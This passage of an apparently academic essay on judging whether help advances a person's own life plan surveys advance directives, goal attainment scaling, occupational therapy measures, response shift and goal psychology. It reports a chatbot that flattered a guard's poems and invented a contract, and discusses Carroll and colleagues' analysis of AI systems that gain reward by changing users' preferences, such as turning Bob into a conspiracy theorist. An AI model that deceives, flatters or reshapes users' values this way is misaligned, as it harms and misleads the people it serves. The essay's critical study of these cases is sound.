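The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't change their minds once they find out. Paul's argument strengthens this point because dementia is at least as hard to imagine in advance as parenthood. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. And if the doctors followed the document, they would be leaving a woman to die who is now contented.

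In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) questioned Dworkin's view of what patients have lost. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they no longer remember their lives as a whole. They think some things are worth caring about, and their self-respect depends on how well they live up to those values. One patient, Dr B, took a psychologist's research project seriously and was proud to take part in it, but had little interest in the day centre's ordinary activities. A patient like this may be unable to work out how to live by his values, but someone else can do that for him, as helpers often do for people who are well. A carer who found him another project would be advancing something he still cares about. She would not have known to do this from an old document or a count of his pleasant hours.

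A person who leaves instructions for her future care can also say how strictly others should follow them. Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's, and how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to overrule that choice. About 39% wanted to give no leeway, and 31% wanted to give complete leeway. So a person who writes instructions may not want others to follow them to the letter.

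Most people leave no clear instructions. Doctors then often ask a relative for a "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what the relative thinks best. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed sixteen studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary illnesses and their proxies tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the proxies were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Proxies did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

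A randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues (2001) had a similar result. Older outpatients filled in advance directives, and some then discussed them with their proxies. Neither the directives nor the discussions made the proxies' predictions of the patients' wishes significantly more accurate, although some pairs felt after the discussions that the proxy understood the patient better. A helper's feeling that she knows what someone would want is therefore weak evidence that she does. These studies asked about particular treatments, though, and a wife who can't predict whether her husband would want a ventilator may still know very well what he has lived for.

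### Helping someone who has no plan yet

Some people are still forming a life plan. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that accounts of assistance such as London and Heidari's assume the person already has a goal or life plan. When someone is still finding out what she wants, we can't judge help only by her progress towards a stated goal. We also have to ask whether the help leaves her better able to understand, revise and take ownership of the future she is moving towards.

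Ji's criticism is fair. London and Heidari could answer that their basic minimum already covers what people need to form a plan, but the minimum is only a threshold. A healthy, educated eighteen-year-old with no idea what to do with her life is above it, yet she has no settled goals by which to rate her options. The model would therefore be of little use in assessing a careers adviser who helped her.

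Ji takes some of his terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions that transform a person and can't easily be undone. A person "opts" when she faces such a decision knowingly, aware of the life she is giving up. She "converts", as Ji uses the word, when something overtakes her agency and moves her into a new outlook. She "drifts" when she makes one small decision after another without noticing that she is committing herself. The nurse opts if she thinks hard about the city and then goes. She drifts if she keeps accepting extra shifts until she has stopped visiting her father. These terms describe how a person enters a life, not how good it turns out to be, so someone can drift into a life she loves.

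Ji worries that AI systems can cause conversion or drift while people still seem to be opting. He describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. A less extreme case is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the training look valuable, while AI is automating the simpler programming tasks that beginners used to do.

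Ordinary deception explains most of the harm to the guard. The student's case is closer to what Ji has in mind, but it may only show that job forecasts can be wrong. Ji is more convincing when he says that the same advice is riskier for someone with little money and nobody else to ask, because one recommendation can become the only guidance she has.

Ji sets three requirements for AI systems that influence such decisions:

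1. Existential honesty: the system should make clear what it can't know, what it assumes about success, and which alternatives it makes less visible.
2. Ecological rationality: its guidance should fit people's actual circumstances, including how much help they have and how well they could survive a mistake.
3. Counterfactual reparation: the institutions responsible should keep alternatives open, and help people return to paths they gave up when the recommended one fails.

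He suggests that evaluators check whether a system reduces or expands a person's ability to think about what goals to pursue, compare alternatives, notice uncertainty, seek support from people and change course. He doesn't offer a scale, but evaluators could measure some of these abilities.

Reparation is the easiest to measure. An auditor can record how many people who ask to go back recover their place or funding, and how long it takes. For ecological rationality, researchers could compare how often people with few advisers and people with many follow the same recommendation, and how much a bad one harms each group. For honesty, reviewers could count how many recommendations state their assumptions and describe a serious alternative. A company could pass that check with a standard disclaimer that nobody reads, so it would also help to ask users what the system doesn't know.

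A careers adviser, human or not, could also ask the eighteen-year-old at the start and again after a month which paths she is considering, what the best argument against her favourite is, and what would change her mind. If she has become more certain but can no longer answer the last two questions, the advice may have weakened her judgment. A shorter list of paths would be weaker evidence of this, since she may have had good reasons for crossing some off.

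### When the helper changes the plan

Someone who helps a person form or revise a plan also influences the standard by which others will judge the help. In London and Heidari's model, this can reverse a verdict. Taking away the writer's part-time work near home failed the life-plan condition because no other option was as good for her family. If somebody persuaded her to stop valuing family, only her ratings for writing would count. The part-time work would then no longer be a maximal option, so taking it away would satisfy the condition. Her husband's decision to move them abroad, which failed before, would count as help because she would write more there than anywhere else.

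Always using her old ratings would prevent this trick, but it would also mean that nobody could help her with a plan she had sensibly revised.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often model a system as choosing actions step by step to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward stands for what the user wants. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system's actions can change what the user wants as well as the rest of the world.

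In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he becomes a believer and at +100 afterwards. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, its running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which a person can have only two sets of preferences and can't go back to the first. If the system can score higher per step, on average, after the change than it ever could before, and it plans far enough ahead, its best policy will always include changing the person.

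Making the system short-sighted prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. If the final Bob judges everything, even a single step makes converting him worthwhile. If the initial Bob judges, a system that meets him when he already believes in conspiracies will keep him believing in them. Fulfilling someone's initial wants can also harm them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he hates it. If his original wishes are the standard, the assistant should still keep him writing poetry.

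Two of the other standards depend on how a person would have changed without the system. One scores the system by the preferences the person would then have had. This rules out helping someone change for the better, and can still lead to bad influence, as it does with Derek. The other forbids the system to alter the person's path at all, which may leave it with almost nothing to do. Another option is to pick a single set of preferences as the correct one, but then somebody has to make that moral choice.

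The last standard, the paper's own proposal, lets the system follow a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. This protects all of the person's possible selves, but those selves rarely agree, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets the standard.

These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same ratings can fit a different story in which the influence is desirable. Bob's ratings would also fit a man who hates the idea of seeing a therapist and is later very glad that he went. No calculation from the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases.

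Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that systems that interact with people will inevitably influence what those people want, and that this needn't be bad. They would let a system try to improve a person's life only within limits on how it may change her. Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a set level, and so must her dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end. They also want her values to rest on sound beliefs and the system to leave her empowered and protected against manipulation.

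If Bob were thoroughly converted, he would satisfy the first two limits, since all his wants would agree and he would be glad of what had happened to him. Ruling out his case therefore depends mostly on the other limits, such as those on false belief and manipulation. People's judgments in hindsight are also less reliable than they seem. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more because they had chosen it, especially when their initial preferences were weak.

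*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI agent could faithfully pursue someone's stated objective while gradually making her less able to revise it. If the nurse told an assistant that she wanted to qualify as soon as possible, it might fill every free evening with studying and decline her invitations. She would make excellent progress but have no time to consider whether she still wanted to qualify. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses having an assistant ask permission before it acts for its user in a new way. Asking permission would help less with many small changes that each seem reasonable than with a single large one.

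### Which plan should set the standard

The cases of the two parents, Bob and Derek show how the simplest standards differ. The table shows whether the change in each case counts as an improvement under each standard.

| Standard | The man adopts | The woman adopts | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | Derek becomes a poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier plan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The later plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
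| Both plans must agree | No | Yes | No | No |

Judging by the later plan gives the worst answer, since what happened to Bob would count as good for him. Judging by the earlier plan avoids that mistake, but it would have kept the man from a life he loves and sent Derek into one he hates. Requiring agreement between the two plans avoids the mistakes about Bob and Derek. The man's adoption still fails this test and the woman's passes, because the result depends only on which life each self prefers, not on how far her ratings of both lives have fallen.

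We could also look at how the change came about. We would ask whether the person had accurate information, could have stopped or gone back, and was free to talk to people who disagreed. We would also ask whether the helper stood to gain from the person's new values. By this standard, a man who adopts a child after months of talking to parents has a claim to be judged by his new values, but Bob doesn't if the system hid the evidence against what it showed him. This standard also distinguishes Bob from the man in therapy, even though their ratings are the same.

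A fair process can still lead to a bad outcome. The woman might learn everything anyone could tell her about adoption, decide freely, and end up much less happy with her life. People will also disagree about what is fair, for example when parents raise a child in their own religion. The brick carrier came to accept her place at the kiln though no one set out to manipulate her, so a helper has to look at the options a person had as well as who influenced them.

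It is therefore best to use the fairness of the process to decide which plan sets the standard, and then to judge the person's progress by that plan separately. If the nurse came to prefer the city through her own work on the wards, her new plan should count, though an honest report would still mention what she lost by the standard of the old one. If her tutors kept telling her that her father was holding her back, and the college needed staff for its own hospital, the plan she arrived with is the safer standard until she has had some time away from them. When someone has dementia, their earlier plan can guide decisions about things they no longer have a view on, but what they still value should count in its own right.

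To make any of these comparisons, a helper needs a record of what the person wanted before the help began. She should write it down at the start, in the person's own words, because both of them may remember it differently as the plan changes.

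## Measures built on people's own goals in care and psychology

Since the 1960s, therapists have written down a patient's goals before treatment begins and later scored the patient's progress towards them. The scores are useful, but they can rise or fall while the patient's life stays the same.

### Goal Attainment Scaling

A mental health centre in Minneapolis gave all its outpatients the same tests, including a standard personality test, whatever problem they came in with. Its clinicians complained that the tests had little to do with what they were treating. In *Goal Attainment Scaling*, Kiresuk and Sherman (1968) proposed that the centre instead make a set of scales for each patient and combine the results into one score.

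Rehabilitation clinics now use the method for people recovering from strokes and injuries. Turner-Stokes, in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, gives clinicians these steps:

1. Agree with the patient on three or four goals and a date for reviewing them.
2. For each goal, describe the result that is most likely if treatment goes as planned. This result scores 0.
3. Describe results that would be somewhat better (+1), much better (+2), somewhat worse (−1) and much worse (−2).
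4. If some goals matter more, give each a weight. One way is to rate its importance and its difficulty from 1 to 3 and multiply them.
5. Record where the patient starts, which is usually −1, or −2 if she could not be doing any worse.
6. On the review date, score each goal and combine the scores.

The formula for combining them is:

T = 50 + 10·Σ(w·x) / √((1 − r)·Σw² + r·(Σw)²)

Here x is the score for a goal, w is its weight, and r is the assumed correlation between goals.

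If clinicians predict well, the scores for each goal will average 0 over many patients, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1. The weighted sum will then also average 0, and the square root in the formula is its standard deviation. The formula includes r, the correlation between goals, because goals tend to succeed or fail together, which makes very high and very low totals more common. Dividing by the square root and multiplying by 10 gives patients' scores a standard deviation of 10, and adding 50 sets their average at 50. Kiresuk and Sherman thought that assuming an r of 0.3 would usually be enough.

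Suppose the nurse and her helper set three equally weighted goals for the first year of her course. They expect her to pass four modules, see her father twice a month and sleep six hours a night. She passes five modules, sees him three times a month and sleeps six hours, which they score as +1, +1 and 0:

T = 50 + (10 × 2) / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20/2.19 ≈ 59

The value of r makes little difference here. T would be about 62 if r were 0 and about 57 if it were 1.

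T depends heavily on the expectations. If the nurse and her helper had expected three modules, one visit a month and five hours' sleep, they might have scored the same year as +2, +2 and +1. T would then be about 73, although she would have passed no more modules and seen no more of her father.

Turner-Stokes suggests checking that a clinic's average score is close to 50, since a clinic that sets cautious goals will score higher. This check won't catch a clinic that is too cautious with some patients and too ambitious with others, and a friend who has helped only one person can't use it. An average of 50 also doesn't show that the treatment worked, because some patients might have reached the expected level without it.

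As a better safeguard, Kiresuk and Sherman wanted clinicians to set the goals first and then assign patients to treatments at random, which would spread any easy goals evenly between the treatments. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* reports on a 2025 study in which heart patients each set one goal before randomisation. But random assignment only makes comparisons between the treatments fair. Kiresuk and Sherman advised caution in comparing scores from different years or from programmes that set goals differently.

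Even with honest expectations, the same recovery can score as better or worse than expected, depending on how the clinic divides and weights the goals. In Turner-Stokes's worked example, a woman who has had a stroke wants to have less shoulder pain, dress herself and drive again. The clinic splits the pain goal into how bad the pain is and how often it wakes her. She does better than expected on the level of pain, as expected on waking and dressing, and worse than expected on driving, because her adapted car hasn't arrived. Her weighted score is 53, where 50 means she did as expected overall. With equal weights, it would be 50. If the clinic hadn't split the pain goal, her weighted score would have been 54 judging by the level of pain alone, or 48 judging by the waking alone.

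### Whose goals the scale records

A patient may want something that the clinic thinks is out of reach. Turner-Stokes gives the example of someone who wants to use an affected hand again but will probably only be able to use it as a prop. She suggests scoring active use as +2 and use as a prop as 0. This keeps the patient's aim on the scale, but if he can only use the hand as a prop, the record will show that treatment went as expected even though it failed by his own plan.

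Kiresuk and Sherman knew that staff might choose goals they could achieve over goals the patient wanted. They proposed recording the patient's own goals separately, so that anyone could see any conflict. They also preferred that the therapist not know which goals the clinic had selected for scoring, because she might then neglect everything else. This would be hard to arrange in modern rehabilitation, where the patient and the therapist usually set the goals together.

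Research can narrow the goals further. Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, explain that the patient's goals should determine the treatment in ordinary care, but a trial counts only goals that its treatment addresses. In a trial of training in planning and organising, for example, a patient could choose to work on budgeting but not on social skills. A good result in such a trial shows progress on one part of his plan, which may not be the part he cares about most.

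The method is unsurprisingly good at detecting change, since clinicians write the scales around the changes they hope to see. *Goal attainment scaling in paediatric rehabilitation* (2007), a review of its use with children, found good sensitivity to change in every included study. It also found that too little was known about the method's reliability and that its scores agreed poorly with other measures. The poor agreement may only mean that the scales capture something the other measures miss, but it could also mean that they measure how well clinicians predict progress.

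Who does the scoring also matters. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure*, a study of hospital mental health programmes, found that clients' own ratings were much more valid than their therapists' ratings. But even the clients' ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the clients adjusted to life in the community.

Bard-Pondarré and colleagues add that researchers use so many versions of the method that it is a family of methods, and that published trials often use it badly. They also object that the T-score looks more exact than it is. For the woman with the stroke, going from needing help with a cardigan to putting it on alone was one step. Putting it on in near-normal time would have been another, and the formula treats the two steps as equal.

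Turner-Stokes compares the method to measuring "with a piece of elastic" and recommends using standard measures alongside it. The nurse's helper could likewise record the plain facts (five modules, three visits a month, six hours' sleep) next to the score. Anyone who thought the goals had been too easy could then judge from those facts.

### Starting from what is difficult

Occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday activities, often use a method that doesn't require a forecast. In the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, a therapist interviews the patient about things that she "wants to do, needs to do, or is expected to do" (*Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*). The patient chooses up to five that are important but difficult. She rates from 1 to 10 how well she does each one and how satisfied she is with that, then rates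 both again after treatment.

Scoring performance and satisfaction separately is useful because a single score would hide which of them had changed. If a man's satisfaction with his cooking rises while his performance stays the same, he may have come to terms with simple meals. The phrase "expected to do" fits the plan view less well, since a woman may list cooking only because her husband expects his dinner. To measure progress on her plan, a helper would have to ask whether she would miss cooking if nobody expected it of her.

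de Waal, Haaksma and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of measurement properties of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, reviewed its use with older people in rehabilitation. Patients' ratings were stable when they repeated the measure, but agreement between different interviewers was only moderate, as was sensitivity to change. Disagreement between interviewers is a bigger problem here than with an ordinary questionnaire, because the interview decides what the therapist will measure.

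In *Interrater Reliability of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM) Within Geriatric Rehabilitation*, Plecht, van Luijk and colleagues (2025) had two therapists interview the same 26 patients a few days apart. The patients' average age was 79, and most of the 355 problems that came up concerned self-care. People who can't wash or dress by themselves will naturally mention that first, but a therapist who stops there won't find out what else they want to do.

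It is also unclear what evidence would show that such a measure is valid. Researchers usually compare it with established measures. For example, Enemark Larsen, Wehberg and Christensen (2020), in *The Validity of the Danish Version of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, compared the Danish version with a general wellbeing index and a standard health questionnaire, among others, in 112 adults. But perfect agreement with a general measure would make the personal measure's interview unnecessary, while a complete lack of agreement would leave it uncertain what the personal measure was measuring.

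The Individually Prioritised Problem Assessment is a similar measure for assistive devices such as wheelchairs. The user names up to seven everyday activities that the device should make easier and rates each from 1 to 5 for importance and for difficulty. The score is the average of importance times difficulty across the activities. After using the device for a while, the user rates the difficulty again, but the importance ratings stay the same.

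*Myoelectrically Controlled FES to Enhance Tenodesis Grip* describes its use with people who have a spinal cord injury and were trying out a device that strengthens their grip by electrical stimulation. Suppose one of them gives these ratings:

| Activity | Importance | Difficulty before | Difficulty with the device | Score before | Score with the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cup | 5 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
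| Writing | 2 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Brushing teeth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | | | | 13 | 9 |

The device has improved his score by 4 points, where the possible change runs from −20 to 20. Almost all of the improvement comes from lifting a cup, because that became much easier and matters most to him.

Because the importance ratings are fixed, he can't improve the score by deciding that writing doesn't matter. But if he has sensibly switched from writing to dictation, the score will still count writing. The list also leaves out new problems that the device causes, such as nightly charging or stares from strangers. A helper should therefore ask at the second interview what has become harder.

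*Effectiveness of the "Cancer Home-Life Intervention" on everyday activities* reports that earlier research found the assessment valid and sensitive to change in older people who use assistive devices. But there is little such research. The systematic review *Available Assistive Technology Outcome Measures* (2023) found the assessment in only one article. *Understanding the Impact of Assistive Technology on Users' Lives in England* (2025) reports that most evaluations look at how well a device works, whether users are satisfied with it, and clinical results such as mobility. These measures could show that the man's grip had become much stronger even if he still couldn't lift a cup.

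### Weighing the parts of a life

All these methods concern particular goals or problems, whereas the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL) covers a person's life as a whole. *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes a short version in which a person names the five areas of life that matter most to her and rates each from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible). She then divides a pie chart among them to show how important each one is. Multiplying each rating by that area's share of the pie and adding up the results gives an index from 0 to 100.

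Suppose the nurse does this twice, a year apart, and gives the same ratings both times but divides the pie differently:

| Area | Rating both times | Share of the pie, first year | Share of the pie, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwifery | 80 | 40% | 60% |
| Her father | 30 | 30% | 10% |
| Health | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Friends | 80 | 10% | 10% |
| Money | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Index | | 60 | 70 |

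Her index rises by 10 points, although no part of her life has got better. She may have thought hard about her priorities, or she may care less about her father because she sees so little of him. The index would be the same in either case, so a helper needs to keep both pie charts and ask her what changed.

The pie chart provides the relative weights that London and Heidari's model lacks, and many people seem willing to draw one. In *Individual quality of life in patients with multiple myeloma*, 64 of the 70 cancer patients approached agreed to the interview. The study also cites several research groups that found the short version valid, reliable and sensitive to change. Researchers developed the short version because the original takes more time and effort, as *Agreement between the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life* (2020) notes.

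Critics mostly object to the final number. *The importance of an idiographic approach for the severe chronic disorders*, which discusses patients with a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, accepts that the score has limitations for research. But it argues that a clinician can learn a good deal about a patient from how the patient chooses and rates the areas. The same seems true for a helper, who can see where to start from a rating of 30 for "her father" but not from an overall index of 60.

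### Asking everyone the same questions

The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire based on Sen's ideas, asks all adults about the same five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. A person chooses one of four levels for each, and researchers convert the answers into an index from 0 to 1. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* explains that the questionnaire's developers interviewed 36 members of the British public about what was important in their lives, and then held 18 more interviews to find the right wording.

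The ICECAP-A questionnaire is about as reliable as one could expect of five short questions. Researchers measure reliability by having people answer twice and calculating a coefficient, which equals 1 when their scores are the same both times. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* (2021) cites figures of 0.72 from Britain and 0.86 from Denmark. The index is less effective at detecting change. *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion* (2021) includes results from a study of 357 adults with knee pain, in which those whose general health improved over six months gained only 0.02 on the index. This may mean that the questionnaire is too coarse, or that better health did little for people's wider capabilities.

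People answering the achievement question report how far they can "achieve and progress" (the wording given in *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression*), but not what they are trying to achieve. A health service can therefore compare the nurse with the man who counts blades of grass, which none of the personal measures allows. But it wouldn't learn if the nurse were progressing towards the wrong thing, for instance because she had stopped caring about midwifery.

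This common list protects only partly against adaptive preferences. The brick carrier would have to answer a question about achievement even if she had never thought of it as a goal. But she would judge for herself how much she could achieve, and if she had never imagined doing the skilled work, she might choose a high level. As with the widows near Calcutta, a helper would need a separate check, such as whether the brick carrier can read her payslip.

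Life satisfaction ratings are simpler still. People may be asked to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, or to say how much they agree with a few statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal. They do the weighing themselves, without listing their goals or saying how much each one matters. This makes the ratings cheap and easy to use with large numbers of people.

If the nurse gave a rating of 7, her helper couldn't tell from it whether the course was going well or her father had moved nearby. The rating might also depend on false beliefs, or on how high her standards are, which makes it hard to compare people with different ambitions. Personal measures that use ratings also have this problem with standards, because a 7 for seeing her father means whatever the nurse takes it to mean that day.

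### When the standard moves

In the 1970s, the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues studied a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, but in interviews they said it had helped them. As *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021) recounts, Howard's team suggested that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic. The team called this a "response shift".

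Researchers now distinguish three forms of it:

- Recalibration: the person uses the scale differently, for example because she has met people who are much more ill.
- Reprioritisation: she changes how much the different parts of her life matter to her.
- Reconceptualisation: she changes what she means by the thing she is rating, such as "quality of life".

Howard's team also proposed a way to detect response shift. After the second rating, people look back and rate how they were at the start, which researchers call a "then-test". Suppose a woman with a bad hip rates her mobility at 6 out of 10 before an operation and at 6 again afterwards. She now rates her earlier mobility at only 3, because she had forgotten what walking without pain was like. Her two original ratings show no change, but comparing the second rating with the then-test shows an improvement of 3 points. The response shift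 is the difference between the 6 she gave at first and the 3 she gives now.

The then-test relies on her memory. She may also assume that she must have been worse before a major operation, and lower her earlier rating to match. Other researchers use statistical models that look for changes in how people's answers relate to each other. If physical symptoms used to correlate closely with people's overall ratings and no longer do, the symptoms have probably become less important to them. These models, like most of the methods in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021), need data from many people, so a helper can't use them to tell whether one person's standards have changed.

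*Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* (2022) reviewed 107 articles, 76 of which detected a response shift. Researchers detected a shift in 32 of the 41 cases where they used the then-test, and in 26 of the 35 where they used the most common statistical model. An earlier review of 101 studies, summarised in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023), put the proportion of studies detecting a shift at 95%. Recalibration was the most common form in that review, with 82 studies, followed by reprioritisation with 20 and reconceptualisation with 4. Most studies have tested only whether a shift occurred, not how large it was, so these counts don't show how much it distorts a typical result.

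Interviews give a better idea of what happens. *Response shifting* (2026) brings together 14 interview studies. Participants judged their health against how ill they had been before, or against people who were worse off. Some changed their priorities to make up for what they could no longer do, and others had to because treatment was so hard on them.

On the plan view, these forms call for different responses. If the woman with the hip still wants to walk to the shops and has only recalibrated, her plan hasn't changed and the helper can check how far she walks. If she has reprioritised and now cares more about painting than walking, her plan has changed. The helper then has to decide which plan should set the standard, and correcting the new ratings back to the old ones would assume that the old plan should. Researchers who treat every response shift as measurement error overlook this choice.

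### What psychologists have learned about goals

Psychologists have also studied people's goals outside the clinic. In 1983, the Canadian psychologist Brian Little published a method based on "personal projects", which can be as small as clearing out a garage or as large as becoming a doctor. People list their current projects and rate each on qualities such as importance, difficulty and progress. They can also rate how much each project helps or hinders the others, which comes close to measuring whether their goals form a plan.

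In studies of university students that Little published with Ian McGregor in 1998, those who expected their projects to succeed tended to be happier, and those whose projects fitted their sense of who they were tended to find more meaning in life. So a student who is succeeding on a degree course that her parents chose could be happy but find little meaning in her life.

The American psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked people how far they pursued each of their goals because of outside pressure, to avoid guilt, because they believed in it, or because they enjoyed it. They counted a goal as fitting the person to the extent that the last two reasons outweighed the first two. In 1999, they reported that people put more sustained effort into goals that fit them and so were more likely to reach them. Reaching such a goal also improved people's wellbeing more than reaching one that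 didn't fit.

This is a reason for a helper to ask the nurse why she wants to be a midwife before helping her become one. But the questions cover only goals a person already has. The brick carrier believes in feeding her children and staying out of debt, so her goals would score well for fit. The method wouldn't reveal anything she had never thought of wanting.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report how closely wellbeing goes along with what people do about their goals:

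- *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* combined 108 samples of people to see whether those who succeed in pursuing their goals feel better.
- Bradshaw et al. (2022) compared intrinsic aspirations, such as close relationships and personal growth, with extrinsic ones, such as wealth and fame.
- *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) drew on 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty.

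The table gives the correlations they found. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The last column converts each into the chance that someone above average in the first respect is also above average in wellbeing, assuming both follow a bell curve. With no link, this chance would be 50%.

| What researchers compared with wellbeing | Correlation | Chance of above-average wellbeing |
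|---|---|---|
| Success in pursuing goals | 0.43 | 64% |
| Being flexible about goals in general | 0.33 | 61% |
| Taking up new goals after a setback | 0.26 | 58% |
| Holding intrinsic aspirations | 0.24 | 58% |
| Giving up goals | −0.03 (not significant) | 49% |
| Holding mainly extrinsic aspirations | −0.22 | 43% |

Success with goals has the strongest link to wellbeing, but about a third of people who are doing better than average at their goals have below-average wellbeing. The link was stronger for making progress than for reaching the goal. This fits Steinfath's suspicion that people who achieve one end soon need another, though it could have other explanations. The link was also stronger in individualistic cultures than in collectivistic ones, so success at personal goals may matter less to how people feel where family or community comes first.

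However, Pomaki, Karoly and Maes, in *Linking Goal Progress to Subjective Well-Being at Work*, followed 172 nurses and found no direct link between progress on their work goals and their wellbeing, measured by job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion.

Theobald et al. (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The further the result was from the goal, the more they changed it, with a correlation of 0.51. A helper who measured only how close people came to their current goals could therefore miss a lot of progress. If the nurse passes all her modules and then aims for distinctions, she may look less successful in her second year than in her first, although she has learned more.

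### Giving up a goal

The 2025 meta-analysis separates letting go of an unattainable goal from finding a new one, though people often do both together. People who let goals go had no more wellbeing than others, but they had less stress, anxiety and depression, with correlations of −0.25, −0.21 and −0.14. People who took up new goals also had less distress, and they had more satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose.

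An earlier meta-analysis had found a small positive link (0.08) between giving up goals and wellbeing, so the evidence for that link has weakened as studies have accumulated. The 2025 review rates its evidence as low to moderate. Most of its studies measured people only once. About two thirds of the results on giving up goals came from a questionnaire about how easily people let go of goals in general, so they are weak evidence of what happens when someone gives up a particular goal.

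If the findings hold, they suggest that a helper should do more than encourage someone to accept a loss. If the nurse's father dies before she can move back, telling her to let go of that part of her plan might spare her some distress, but helping her find something else to care about might do her more good.

But the figures would look just as good if the new goal were an adaptive preference. If the brick carrier gives up hope of the skilled work and decides to keep the tidiest house in the village, she has let one goal go and taken up another, and she may well feel better for it. The correlations don't distinguish her from a pianist who injures her hand and becomes a fine teacher, because they don't show whether the person had to give up her goal or somebody could have removed the obstacle.

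### What correlations with happiness can show

The correlation of 0.43 between people's success at their goals and their wellbeing doesn't favour the plan theory, hedonism or the list theory, because all three predict a positive correlation. A hedonist can say that progress is good for people because it makes them feel good, and someone who believes in a fixed list of goods can say that achievement is on it. Psychologists in these studies also measure wellbeing mostly by asking people how satisfied or cheerful they are, which isn't how a plan theorist defines it.

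A perfect correlation between success and happiness would not show which theory is right either. The theories disagree about cases where a person has one without the other, and how often those cases occur does not settle the disagreement. For example, a writer might finish the novel she had always hoped to write but be miserable throughout. On the plan view, her life may have gone well in the way that matters most, while a hedonist would deny this.

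The figures for aspirations have the same limits. People who mainly want wealth and fame report less wellbeing than those who want friendship and growth, which may encourage someone who believes in a fixed list. But unhappy people may turn to money for security, and a correlation across thousands of people doesn't show that wanting money is bad for each of them. Getting rich may be the right goal for a man who wants to bring his family to join him.

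It is also unclear how much of the link between progress and wellbeing reflects actual progress. Smyth et al. (2023), in *What constitutes successful goal pursuit?*, compared people's sense of their progress with objective measures of it. The objective measures accounted for 5% to 39% of the variation in how much progress people felt they had made, depending on the study. Someone in a good mood may think both her goals and her life are going well. This would produce a correlation even if her mood had nothing to do with what she had achieved, though cheerful people may also get more done.

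None of this research shows whether people need an overall plan, because it compares people who are doing well at their goals with people who are doing badly. The easy-going man who never planned anything but likes his job, his wife and his children would probably report good progress if a psychologist asked him to list his projects. To test Mintoff's advice, researchers would have to teach some people to plan their lives, give others no such training, and follow both groups for years.

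The correlations are more useful for deciding whether a helper can measure satisfaction instead of progress. A correlation of 0.43 makes satisfaction a poor substitute, but a mismatch between the two is worth following up. If the nurse is passing everything but feels wretched, she may be missing her father, she may have stopped caring about midwifery, or she may be depressed, and each calls for different help.

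## Judging whether an AI assistant has helped

A friend who notices that the nurse is passing everything but feels wretched can ask her why. A company whose AI assistant has millions of users can't interview them all, so it needs something it can record or test automatically. Developers also use such measures in training, adjusting the assistant until it scores well. A flaw in the measure can therefore change the assistant's behavior as well as its score.

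### What users approve of

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers also collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a second program, called a preference model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the preference model. On the plan view, ratings have the advantage that the user does the judging. But she judges while reading, so her rating may reflect a passing preference rather than her considered values.

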